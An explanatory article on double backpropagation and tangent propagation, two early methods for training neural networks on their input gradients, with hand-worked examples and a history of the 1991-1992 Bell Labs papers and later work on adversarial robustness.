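# Double backpropagation and tangent propagation: training neural networks on their input gradients

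## What is an input gradient, and why would anyone train on it?

Double backpropagation and tangent propagation are two methods for training a neural network on its derivatives as well as its outputs. Researchers at or around AT&T Bell Laboratories published them in 1991 and 1992, while working on machines that read handwritten digits. Ordinary training pushes a network towards the right output on each example. These two methods also control how fast the output, or the error in it, changes when the input changes a little. Few people used either method for the next two decades. Interest returned in the late 2010s, mostly because researchers had found that tiny changes to an image could make good networks misread it.

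### Networks, losses and the backward pass

A neural network is a function of its input and its weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. A network that recognizes digits has ten outputs, one score per digit. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, for instance half the sum of the squared differences. Training searches for weights that make the loss small over a set of examples.

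That search needs to know how the loss responds to each weight, and backpropagation supplies the answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between actual and desired output. Each round has a forward pass and a backward pass. Take a network with one hidden layer, input x, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, activation function g and target t (the constants are left out). The forward pass computes

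- h = g(W₁x), the hidden layer
- y = W₂h, the output
- L = ½‖y − t‖², the loss

The backward pass then works from the end towards the beginning:

- e = y − t, the rate at which the loss changes with each output
- e hᵀ, the gradient for W₂
- d = g′(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂ᵀe), the same rate carried back through W₂ and the activation function
- d xᵀ, the gradient for W₁

Here ᵀ transposes a matrix or vector, g′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Ordinary training stops here because every weight now has its gradient. One more multiplication, W₁ᵀd, carries the rates back through the first layer and gives the *input gradient*, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, with the weights held fixed. For an image, it holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter.

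Derivatives with respect to pixels can be computed in the same way as derivatives with respect to weights. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, treats backpropagation as a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which breaks a function into elementary operations, stores every intermediate value on the way forward, and applies the chain rule from the final value back to the arguments. Ye's worked example has no weights, only a formula in three variables, and the reverse sweep ends with the derivatives for those three. Ye estimates that computing a full gradient often takes about four to five times as much work as evaluating the function once, however many arguments there are. An input gradient is therefore easy to compute. Training on it takes more work because its size depends on the weights, so the training procedure has to differentiate the backward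 pass as well.

### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

Several different quantities go by the name of "gradient" in this literature, and a model small enough to check by hand keeps them apart. It has two inputs, two outputs and no activation function:

- y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂
- y₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂

At the input (1, 2), the outputs are (5, 3). If the targets are (4, 5), the errors are (1, −2) and the loss is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5.

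The *gradient of one output* is the vector of that output's derivatives with respect to each input. For a linear function, these derivatives are the coefficients (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024), so the gradient is (3, 1) for y₁ and (−1, 2) for y₂.

The *Jacobian* stacks the gradients of all the outputs into a matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. Here its rows are (3, 1) and (−1, 2). A recognizer with ten outputs that takes 16-by-16-pixel images has a Jacobian with 10 rows and 256 columns, or 2,560 derivatives per image.

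From here on, "input gradient" will usually mean the *gradient of the loss*, which has one entry per input, however many outputs there are. It is the sum of the Jacobian's rows, weighted by the output errors: 1 × (3, 1) − 2 × (−1, 2) = (5, −3). Raising x₁ by 0.01 moves the loss from 2.5 to 2.5505, close to the predicted rise of 0.05. Raising x₁ by 1 moves the loss from 2.5 to 12.5, a rise of 10 where the gradient predicts 5. Derivatives describe a function only very close to a point, so a method that trains them acts directly only at the training examples. Any effect it has further away depends on the smoothness of the network.

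The *directional derivative* is the rate at which an output changes when the input moves along a given vector v. Formally, it is the limit of (f(x + δv) − f(x))/δ as δ shrinks to zero, and it equals the Jacobian times v. In the example, moving along (2, 1) changes the outputs at the rates (7, 0). The second rate is zero even though that output's gradient, (−1, 2), is not. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) explains that a program can compute the outputs and their directional derivatives together in a single forward run, without building the whole Jacobian.

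| Quantity | Size for n inputs and m outputs | Value with targets (4, 5) | Value with targets (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | n | (5, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient of output y₁ | n | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Jacobian | m × n | rows (3, 1), (−1, 2) | rows (3, 1), (−1, 2) |
| Directional derivative along (2, 1) | m | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |

If the targets are (5, 3), as in the last column, the model fits them exactly, so the errors and the gradient of the loss are both zero. But y₁ still changes by three units for every unit change in x₁. A small loss gradient can therefore mean that the network is insensitive to its input, or only that its output is close to the target for this example.

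The same thing happens in a modern classifier. The network produces raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) proves that the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian, where the weights are the predicted probabilities minus the correct label (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). When the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99, each weight is at most 0.01 in magnitude, however sensitive the logits are to the input.

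Published descriptions often blur the difference between the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the output. The abstract of *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) calls the extra training term "a function of the Jacobian". Varga and colleagues introduce the same method as a penalty on the gradient of the network's output, but a few pages later write it as a penalty on the gradient of the loss. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) also uses the loss gradient, then applies the chain rule to write it as the transposed Jacobian times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The descriptions are therefore compatible, but they would lead a programmer to different penalties. Penalizing every entry of the Jacobian takes one gradient term per output, or ten for a digit recognizer, while penalizing the loss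 gradient takes only one.

The Jacobian of a single linear layer is its weight matrix, as Varga and colleagues point out, so penalizing the squares of its entries is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. In a network with activation functions, the Jacobian varies from one input to the next. A gradient penalty (any term in the training loss that depends on an input gradient) can therefore act on the network's behaviour at a particular image in a way that a penalty on the weights cannot.

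### A digit recognizer with very few digits

The practical problem in 1991 was a shortage of training examples. In *Tangent Prop*, the paper that introduced tangent propagation, Simard, Victorri and colleagues trained a digit recognizer with 1,060 free parameters on sets that doubled in size from 10 to 320 images. Ten images cannot determine that many parameters, so many weight settings fit them, and most of them will depend on accidental features of the ten images.

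Their paper illustrates the remedy with a curve through four points. A flexible curve can pass through all four and still be far from the true function between them. If its slope at those points must also match the true function's slope, the curve follows the function much more closely. Each example now supplies a slope as well as a value. The gain can be larger with many inputs, since there is a slope for every direction in which the input can move.

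Training on slopes requires knowing what they should be, and a label doesn't provide that. Labeling an image as a 3 doesn't specify how the score for 3 should respond to the brightness of a particular pixel. But for some changes, the right slope is obvious. A 3 that has moved slightly to the left, or turned by a degree or two, is still a 3, so the outputs should not change, and their directional derivatives along that movement should be zero. Simard and colleagues wanted to put this knowledge into the network.

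Drucker and Le Cun made a broader assumption, that for a network to do well on images it has not seen, small changes in the input should ideally not change the outputs. This requires no knowledge about images, but that also makes it a cruder assumption, because some small changes matter. A short extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7. A recognizer whose outputs never changed would give the same answer for every image, so this preference has to be balanced against the ordinary loss, with a coefficient that sets its weight.

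Researchers later wanted the same thing for a different reason. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, credit a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with showing that such images can look to people just like ones the network classifies correctly. Many attacks use the input gradient to find the change. The simplest moves every pixel by the same small amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. In the two-input model, a step of 0.1 moves the input from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9) and raises the loss from 2.5 to about 3.4. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the small effects of changing each one add up, so shrinking the input gradient looks like a natural defence.

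### Dates, and the difference between the two methods

Writers date both methods sometimes to 1991 and sometimes to 1992, and there is some basis for each date. The earliest paper on double backpropagation that Varga and colleagues could trace is by Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun, from the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Seattle in July 1991. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) followed at a workshop in Princeton around the start of October. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* in November 1992.

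Le Cun also co-wrote *Tangent Prop*, with Patrice Simard and John Denker of Bell Labs and Bernard Victorri of the University of Caen. They presented it at the NIPS conference in Denver, held from 2 to 5 December 1991, and the proceedings are dated 1992, according to the *NIPS 1991* listing in dblp, a computer science bibliography. "Tangent Prop" is their name for tangent propagation.

Double backpropagation adds the squared size of the loss's input gradient to the loss, which penalizes sensitivity in every input direction. Tangent propagation trains the directional derivatives of the outputs, usually towards zero, and only along tangent vectors. These are the directions in which an image starts to move under changes the designer has chosen, such as a small rotation.

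## How does double backpropagation work, and what did it achieve in 1992?

Double backpropagation leaves the network as it is and changes only the quantity that training minimizes. In place of the ordinary loss E (for "energy", the term Drucker and Le Cun use), training minimizes

E + λ‖∂E/∂x‖²

Here ∂E/∂x is the input gradient, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, and λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the loss flat around the training examples and less on fitting them. Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, Etmann omits the factor of ½ from the squared error, which doubles the loss and quadruples the penalty, so λ = 0.1 in that version has the same effect as λ = 0.2 with the ½.

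### The backward pass as extra layers

Training on this sum requires the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights. The backward pass computes the input gradient in steps that each multiply a vector by a weight matrix or by the slopes of the activation function, much as a layer does. One can therefore attach the backward pass to the end of the forward pass and treat the two as a single network of twice the depth, whose output is the input gradient. Ordinary backpropagation through this longer network gives the penalty's weight gradient. Etmann explains the method this way and notes that Drucker and Le Cun had already noticed this in 1992.

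Unlike an ordinary network, the doubled network contains every weight matrix twice, once in the original half and once, transposed, in the attached half, so each matrix's gradient is the sum of two contributions. The attached half also receives the output errors and the slopes at the hidden units from the original half. According to Etmann, these cross-connections make the derivation difficult because they let a weight affect the penalty by several routes.

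For a network with one hidden layer, the doubled network computes

- a = W₁x, the total input to each hidden unit
- h = g(a), the hidden layer
- y = W₂h, the output
- e = y − t, the output errors
- b = W₂ᵀe, the errors carried back through W₂
- d = g′(a) ⊙ b, the same rates carried back through the activation function
- s = W₁ᵀd, the input gradient
- P = ‖s‖², the penalty

The original network ends at y, and everything from e onwards belongs to the loss and the attached half. Backpropagation now runs up this list from the bottom. P_s is the rate at which P changes with s, P_d is the rate at which it changes with d, and so on. The table gives each rate, with values for the smallest possible case, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with x = 1, W₁ = 1, W₂ = 2 and t = 1. The hidden unit squares its input, so g(a) = a². Practical networks use other functions, but squaring keeps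 the numbers whole. The list then gives a = 1, h = 1, y = 2, e = 1, b = 2, d = 4, s = 4 and P = 16.

| Rate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P_s | 2s | 8 |
| P_d | W₁P_s | 8 |
| P_b | g′(a) ⊙ P_d | 16 |
| P_y | W₂P_b | 32 |
| P_h | W₂ᵀP_y | 64 |
| P_a | g′(a) ⊙ P_h + g″(a) ⊙ b ⊙ P_d | 128 + 32 = 160 |
| Gradient for W₁ | d P_sᵀ + P_a xᵀ | 32 + 160 = 192 |
| Gradient for W₂ | e P_bᵀ + P_y hᵀ | 16 + 32 = 48 |

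In both weight gradients, the first term comes from the attached half and the second from the original half. Based on the table's gradient of 48, raising W₂ from 2 to 2.01 should raise P by about 0.48. Computed directly, P rises from 16 to about 16.485.

Going backwards through the attached half means multiplying by W₁, then by the slopes, then by W₂, which is the order of a forward pass. The remaining steps follow the order of an ordinary backward pass. The only quantity not needed in ordinary backpropagation is g″, the rate at which the activation function's slope changes. It appears because changing W₁ changes a, and with it the slope g′(a) that the attached half uses.

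The training step then adds λ times these gradients to the gradients of E. The gradients of E need no second backward pass, because they are e hᵀ and d xᵀ, and the doubled network has already computed e and d. Etmann points out that penalties on other derivatives, such as those of the outputs, don't allow this reuse.

Software now computes these derivatives automatically. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes double backpropagation as two passes of automatic differentiation. The first differentiates the loss with respect to the inputs, and the second differentiates the resulting penalty with respect to the weights. Varga and colleagues write the penalty as a single statement in TensorFlow, a neural network library. They note that Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand.

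### A linear unit worked by hand

The penalty's effect on the weights is easier to see in a model with no hidden layer. A linear unit with weights w = (2, −1) and input x = (1, 1) has output w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 1. If the target is 0, the residual e, the output minus the target, is also 1, and the loss E = ½e² is 0.5. The input gradient is e times w, or (2, −1), so the penalty is 2² + (−1)² = 5.

For any weights and any residual, the penalty equals e²‖w‖². Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives its weight gradient two parts:

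2e‖w‖²x + 2e²w = (10, 10) + (4, −2) = (14, 8)

The weight gradient of E itself is ex = (1, 1), so with λ = 0.1, training moves the weights against (1, 1) + 0.1 × (14, 8) = (2.4, 1.8).

The part (10, 10) is ten times the ordinary gradient, so a step against it shrinks the residual, as ordinary training would. The multiplier is 2‖w‖², so this effect is stronger when the function is steep. The part (4, −2) is twice the weight vector, so a step against it shrinks both weights towards zero, as weight decay does. Here, though, the strength of the decay is proportional to the squared residual.

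These two parts can push a weight in opposite directions. A step of 0.01 against (14, 8) moves the weights from (2, −1) to (1.86, −1.08), so the second weight moves further from zero. The penalty still falls from 5 to 2.81. Stepping against (10, 10) alone would lower it to 3.08, and stepping against (4, −2) alone would lower it only to 4.61. Most of the fall comes from fitting the example better rather than from making the function flatter.

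### Why the penalty vanishes at an exact fit

If the target is 1 instead of 0, the same unit fits the example exactly. The residual is zero, so the penalty and its weight gradient are also zero. The same is true of a unit with weights (200, −199), which also outputs 1 at (1, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.01 would change that unit's output by 2, but the penalty is zero because the loss is at its minimum at this input, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum however sharply it curves there.

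For a linear unit trained on several examples, the whole objective takes a simple form. The slope w is the same at every input, so the loss and penalty add up to

(½ + λ‖w‖²) × the sum of the squared residuals

If the weights fit every example exactly, the error and the penalty are both zero for any λ, so the penalty can change the solution only if some error has to remain. Suppose a unit with one weight receives the input 1 twice, once with target 1 and once with target 3. Ordinary training gives the average, w = 2. With λ = 0.1, the best weight is about 1.77, because making the function flatter reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. If both targets were 2, the best weight would be exactly 2 for any λ.

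Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, relay a related warning that, with the loss used in 1992, the penalty has little or no effect once the network classifies well, so λ has to be large. A large λ helps while small errors remain because it scales up the remaining penalty, but it cannot make the penalty act on an example that the network fits exactly. Double backpropagation therefore has most of its effect early in training and on examples that the network has trouble with.

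Seck and colleagues add that a different loss function might avoid the problem, but cross-entropy, the usual choice for modern classifiers, does not. Its input gradient contains the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, just as the gradient of the squared error contains the residual. With two classes, raising the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks that gap by a factor of 50 and the penalty, which squares it, by a factor of 2,500, even if the logits remain equally sensitive to the input.

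Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the penalty never quite disappears. But a network can reduce it by becoming steeper. Take a classifier with a single input x in which the logit for the right class exceeds the other by kx, so that k measures how steeply the scores respond to the input. At x = 1:

| Steepness k | Probability of the right class | Squared input gradient of the loss | Squared gradient of the logit difference |
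|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.072 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.057 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0011 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000002 | 100 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the scores become ten times as steep while the penalty falls by a factor of about 350,000. Steeper scores make the classifier more confident, and when it is very confident, a tiny change in the input barely changes the loss. A larger change can still move the input across the boundary between the classes, where the loss rises quickly.

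### Penalizing the outputs instead

Penalizing the gradients of the outputs avoids this problem because those gradients do not contain the residual. For the linear unit, the gradient of the output is w, the penalty is ‖w‖² = 5, and the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is 2w = (4, −2), whatever the target. Seck and colleagues choose a penalty of this kind for the same reason. They sum the absolute values of the entries in every output's gradient, rather than the squares, because of the attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount. To a first approximation, such an attack changes an output by at most that amount times the sum of the absolute values in that output's gradient.

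Such a penalty has the disadvantage that it changes the weights even when the fit is already right. For the earlier unit with weights (2, −1), input (1, 1) and target 1, double backpropagation doesn't change the weights because they are already optimal. With the penalty 0.1 × ‖w‖², the best weights are about (0.45, 0.45), which make the function much flatter but give an output of 0.91 instead of 1. This error often doesn't matter in a classifier, which only needs to give the right class the highest score.

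For networks with several outputs, Varga and colleagues compare penalizing the Jacobian of the logits with penalizing the Jacobian of the predicted probabilities. Penalizing the probabilities' Jacobian has some of the same trouble as penalizing the loss gradient, because softmax flattens out as the classifier becomes confident. In the one-input classifier above, the gradient of the right class's probability falls from about 0.2 at k = 1 to less than 0.0005 at k = 10. Varga and colleagues prefer the logits because a penalty computed after the softmax also passes weaker gradients back to the weights.

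Varga and colleagues avoid computing a separate gradient for every output by combining the logits into one sum with random coefficients and penalizing the gradient of that sum. For example, the two-input model from earlier has a Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), whose squared entries add up to 15. If each coefficient is +1 or −1 at random, the gradient of the sum is, up to sign, equally likely to be (2, 3), with squared size 13, or (4, −1), with squared size 17. The average squared size is also 15, so over many training steps this method penalizes the full Jacobian while computing only one gradient per step.

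Penalizing the outputs is not necessarily better, because the loss gradient concentrates the penalty on examples where an error remains. In Varga and colleagues' own tests on handwritten digits, double backpropagation gave higher accuracy than the alternatives. Penalizing only the logit of the correct class gave slightly lower accuracy in their tests than the random sum.

### What Drucker and Le Cun found

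In their 1991 workshop paper on character recognition, Drucker and Le Cun report that double backpropagation improves on ordinary training, as measured by performance on test data. For the 1992 journal article, they tried the method with several architectures and several test sets. They report "significant improvement", especially with architectures that had already performed very well under ordinary backpropagation. This is more informative than a gain on weak networks would have been, because a good architecture has already removed the easy errors that almost any remedy could fix.

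All these networks were small. According to Varga and colleagues, slow hardware and the lack of software for symbolic differentiation limited the experiments to networks with two hidden layers. Etmann writes that the 1992 article derives the formulas for only one hidden layer. The two accounts need not conflict, because the derivation extends to more layers by repeating the steps in the table above.

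Drucker and Le Cun also found that networks trained with double backpropagation had smaller weights than networks trained in the ordinary way, and that their units' outputs spent more time in the linear region. This region is the nearly straight part, around zero, of the S-shaped activation functions used at the time, such as tanh, which level off at both ends. A unit with small weights receives small inputs and stays in the linear region, while a unit with large weights is usually saturated, meaning that it sits on one of the flat ends.

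Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, explain that saturation is a danger because a unit with large weights is flat over most of its input range but extremely steep in the middle. With a single input and a weight of 5, a tanh unit has a slope of 5 at input 0 and about 0.0009 at input 1. With a weight of 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.39. A network that relies on saturated units can behave well on its training examples and still change abruptly between them.

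These figures also show that the penalty doesn't guarantee the result Drucker and Le Cun observed. If the only training example is at input 1, the unit with weight 5 has by far the smaller slope there, so the penalty could favour the saturated unit. Whether training moves towards small or large weights may depend on where it starts. At input 1, the slope of the tanh unit rises as the weight grows from zero, peaks at a weight of about 0.77 and then falls, so the penalty pushes weights below the peak down and weights above it up. Networks usually start with small weights, so the penalty would shrink the weights of most units. This explanation fits the 1992 finding, though the single unit leaves out the other layers and the effect of the ordinary loss.

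Weight decay would also have produced smaller weights, and it is much simpler. Flake and Pearlmutter regard it as arguably optimal for a model whose output is linear in its weights, because small weights and small derivatives are then the same thing. A network with hidden layers can have one without the other, as the tanh unit shows, and Flake and Pearlmutter cite the 1992 article for the point that weight decay can do worse in such networks. They describe double backpropagation as an elegant combination of weight decay and training with noise, which means adding small random changes to the inputs. Double backpropagation penalizes large derivatives directly, unlike weight decay, and calculates the penalty exactly, unlike training with noise, which relies on random sampling.

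In a later survey of his research, LeCun says that double backpropagation makes the learned functions smoother, and therefore more robust to small distortions of the input. But the distortions that matter most in handwriting are often large when measured pixel by pixel. Moving a thin pen stroke sideways by its own width turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black. The digit stays the same, but the input changes a lot, and double backpropagation treats the direction of that change no differently from any other.

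## How does tangent propagation teach a network to ignore chosen changes?

A 16-by-16-pixel image is a point in a space with 256 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Rotating the image moves the point along a curve, and shifting it sideways or enlarging it moves the point along other curves. Tangent propagation trains the network to keep its outputs constant when the input starts to move along curves the designer has chosen.

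These curves bend a lot. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, a 1998 review chapter by the method's inventors, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, points out that when an image of an 8 moves upwards, some pixels switch between black and white several times as the strokes pass over them. But any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, and the tangent vector gives its direction there.

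### Computing a tangent vector

To find the tangent vector for rotation, Simard and colleagues rotate the image by a tiny angle, subtract the original from the rotated image pixel by pixel, and divide the result by the angle. Few pixels land exactly on the grid after the rotation, so the program estimates the brightness at each grid point from the pixels around it. The tangent vector has one number per pixel, so it is also an image, showing where the picture gets brighter or darker as it starts to turn.

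Suppose a row of seven pixels across a blurred pen stroke has the values (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), where larger numbers mean more ink. Shifting the stroke right by 0.1 pixels, with straight-line interpolation between neighbours, gives (0, 0, 0.9, 1.9, 1.1, 0.1, 0). Subtracting the original and dividing by 0.1 gives the tangent vector (0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0). The shift reduces the ink on the left of the stroke and adds ink on the right.

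Adding this vector to the original gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0), the same stroke one pixel further right. Adding it twice doesn't move the stroke two pixels, because the straight line no longer follows the curve that far out. The result is (0, 0, −1, 0, 3, 2, 0), which has negative ink in one place and too much in another.

Smoothing the image beforehand keeps the line a good approximation for larger changes. Simard and colleagues replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using weights from a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Smoothing also makes the derivative well defined for images that contain only black and white. But too much smoothing destroys information. In related work on 16-by-16 digits, Simard and colleagues got the best results from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel. With more smoothing, the lower loop of a 5 could close up, and their program classified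 it as a 6.

### The extra term in the loss

For each training image and each tangent vector, the designer specifies a desired directional derivative for every output. The regularizer, meaning the term that training adds to the ordinary loss E, is the squared gap between the desired and actual values:

R = the sum over the tangent vectors v of ‖desired derivative − Jv‖²

Here J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs, so Jv is the actual directional derivative. Training minimizes E + μR, where the positive number μ weights the regularizer, as λ does in double backpropagation. Simard and colleagues call μ "tremendously important" because it sets the balance between fitting the labels and fitting the derivatives.

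The desired derivative is usually zero, but it can have other values. The European patent application *Training system for neural networks* (Denker, Le Cun and Simard, 1993) gives the example of a network that controls a robot arm. Its inputs are the angles, velocities and accelerations of the joints, and its outputs set the torques. When the arm picks up a heavier load, the torques ought to change, so the desired derivatives are not necessarily zero.

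The linear unit from the previous section shows how this regularizer differs from the other penalties. With weights (2, −1), input (1, 1) and target 1, the unit fits its example exactly. Suppose the designer knows that the output should stay the same when the input moves along (1, −1), so that the first value rises as the second falls. The actual directional derivative is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so R is 9. The three penalties lead to different weights:

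| Penalty | Best weights | Output at (1, 1) | Derivative along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation, starting from (2, −1) | (2, −1), unchanged | 1 | 3 |
| Squared gradient of the output, with coefficient 0.1 | about (0.45, 0.45) | 0.91 | 0 |
| Tangent propagation, any positive μ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

Only tangent propagation removes the unwanted sensitivity while keeping the exact fit, because the unit can still respond to changes in other directions. For a 256-pixel image, two tangent vectors restrict two directions and leave 254 free.

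### The algorithm, layer by layer

The program computes Jv by passing the tangent vector v forward through a linearized copy of the network. This copy has the same weights but multiplies by the slope of each activation function instead of applying the function. The slopes come from the ordinary forward pass on the image.

The table below shows the algorithm's steps for a network with one hidden layer and desired derivatives of zero. As before, a is the total input to each hidden unit, g the activation function, h the hidden layer, y the output and e the output error. The new quantities u, m and r are the rates at which a, h and y change as the input moves along v. R_r is the rate at which R changes with r, and so on. The values are for a network with two inputs, one hidden unit that squares its total input, and one output, with x = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), W₁ = (1, 1), W₂ = 2, t = 1 and μ = 0.1.

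| Stage | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Image forward | a = W₁x | 1 |
| | h = g(a) | 1 |
| | y = W₂h, with error e = y − t | 2, with error 1 |
| Tangent vector forward | u = W₁v | 1 |
| | m = g′(a) ⊙ u | 2 |
| | r = W₂m, with R = ‖r‖² | 4, with R = 16 |
| Tangent backward pass | R_r = 2r | 8 |
| | R_m = W₂ᵀR_r | 16 |
| | R_u = g′(a) ⊙ R_m | 32 |
| Ordinary backward pass | A = g′(a) ⊙ W₂ᵀe + μ g″(a) ⊙ u ⊙ R_m | 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 |
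| Gradient for W₁ | A xᵀ + μ R_u vᵀ | (7.2, 0) + (0, 3.2) = (7.2, 3.2) |
| Gradient for W₂ | e hᵀ + μ R_r mᵀ | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 |

Each weight gradient has one term from the image and one from the tangent vector. A, the rate at which E + μR changes with a, depends on both the image and the tangent vector. A includes a term with g″, for the same reason as in double backpropagation. Here that term adds 3.2 to the gradient for the first weight, even though the first entry of v is zero.

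A step of 0.01 against these gradients lowers E from 0.5 to about 0.25 and R from 16 to about 12.6. A program with several tangent vectors repeats the tangent passes for each one. The 1998 chapter instead recommends alternating between an ordinary update on one image and an update for a single tangent vector, because the network learns faster this way than with all the tangent vectors at once. Once trained, the network classifies images in the usual way and at the usual speed.

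Denker and colleagues also describe a simpler version based on a finite difference. One copy of the network processes the original image, and a second copy with shared weights processes a slightly altered one. Training pushes the difference between their outputs towards a desired value. This needs only ordinary backpropagation, and it also works when the designer knows how the outputs for two particular inputs should differ but doesn't know the derivative.

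### Why a few tangent vectors cover many distortions

A digit on an envelope may be shifted, tilted and stretched at the same time, and a designer cannot list every combination. Fortunately, there is no need to. The theory of Lie groups, which are families of transformations that vary smoothly, implies that combining small transformations amounts to adding multiples of their tangent vectors. The directional derivative along such a sum is the same sum of the separate directional derivatives:

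J(αv₁ + βv₂) = αJv₁ + βJv₂

If the network has zero derivatives along v₁ and v₂, it has zero derivatives along every combination of them. A network that ignores small horizontal and vertical shifts therefore ignores small diagonal shifts too.

A small linear distortion of a flat image is described by six numbers, four for how it stretches and turns the image and two for how it shifts it, so six tangent vectors cover every such distortion. In the formulas below, p and q are a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and f_p and f_q are the rates at which the smoothed brightness changes in those directions. The sign of each formula depends on the direction of the distortion, which doesn't matter when the desired derivative is zero.

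| Change to the image | Tangent vector at each pixel |
|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | f_p |
| Vertical shift | f_q |
| Rotation about the centre | q f_p − p f_q |
| Enlargement | p f_p + q f_q |
| Stretching horizontally while squeezing vertically | p f_p − q f_q |
| Stretching along one diagonal while squeezing along the other | q f_p + p f_q |

Other distortions are combinations of these. Half the sum of the enlargement and the horizontal stretch is p f_p, which stretches the image horizontally without changing its height. Half the sum of the rotation and the diagonal stretch is q f_p, which slants the digit like italic type. Rotation about a point other than the centre is rotation about the centre plus a shift.

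Simard and colleagues add a seventh tangent vector for the thickness of the pen stroke, which varies with the pressure on the pen and the paper's absorbency. The vector's value at each pixel is √(f_p² + f_q²), so it is largest at the edges of the stroke. Thickening doesn't belong to a Lie group of the same kind, because how each point moves depends on the picture. The tangent vector is still usable, though, and they describe it as extremely useful for handwriting.

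### The two experiments

The digit experiment in *Tangent Prop* used 480 black-and-white handwritten digits. Simard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 10 to 320 of them and tested it on 160 others. They smoothed the images with a Gaussian half a pixel wide and used two tangent vectors per image, one for horizontal shifts and one for vertical shifts. The network had 10 outputs, so each image supplied 20 desired derivatives as well as 10 desired outputs. Ten images therefore supplied 300 target values instead of 100. This was still far fewer than the network's 1,060 free parameters, but it constrained them much more tightly.

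Simard and colleagues compared the test error with that of ordinary backpropagation at each training set size to illustrate the method's advantages, but the data probably favoured their method. The number of images, the split and the size of the network all match those in a 1989 report by Le Cun, in which the 480 images came from only 120 drawings, each placed at four neighbouring horizontal positions. If these were the same images, many of the test digits were shifted copies of training digits, and the tangent vectors described these same shifts. In the 1989 report, the same network classified 98.4% of the test digits correctly after ordinary training on 320 images, which left very little room for improvement with that many training images. Simard and colleagues also ran tests with all six tangent vectors but did not report the error rates.

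The other experiment compared tangent propagation with training on distorted copies, an early form of data augmentation. The task was to fit a function of one variable with three plateaus, using a network with 20 hidden units. One network trained on several points spread across each plateau. The other trained on a single point per plateau, with a desired derivative of zero. Simard and colleagues tuned both methods and tested them on the spread-out points.

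| | Distorted copies | Tangent propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward propagations per sweep through the training set | 9 | 6 |
| Sweeps until performance was stable | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| Forward propagations in total | 72,000 | 7,800 |

The ratio of the totals is about 9, which Simard and colleagues round to a speedup of about 10. Their explanation is that an image and its slightly shifted copy produce almost the same weight updates, so the network learns very little from the difference between them.

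Suppose the network already fits an example exactly, and a copy lies a small distance ε away along the tangent vector. The output at the copy is off by about εr, where r is the directional derivative, so the copy adds about ½ε²r² to the loss. This is the tangent propagation penalty with μ = ½ε². For ε = 0.1, μ is only 0.005. The designer can strengthen the effect only by moving the copy further away, but a copy that moves too far may leave the plateau or turn into a different digit. In tangent propagation, the designer can make μ as large as they like without moving a copy.

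This argument also applies to digit recognition, but the factor of 10 may not. Simard and colleagues designed the task to show the advantage, and it has only one input, so a single tangent direction covers every way the input can change. *An efficient algorithm for learning invariance in adaptive classifiers* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1992), a conference paper on the same method, mentions "tremendous speed advantages" in its abstract.

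### Evidence from a related method

*Tangent Prop* ends by saying that large-scale tests on handwritten zip codes were in progress. The 1998 chapter repeats the two experiments from 1991 and says that "not many experiments have been done with tangent propagation". Its large-scale results come from tangent distance, a related method that Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992) introduced in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*.

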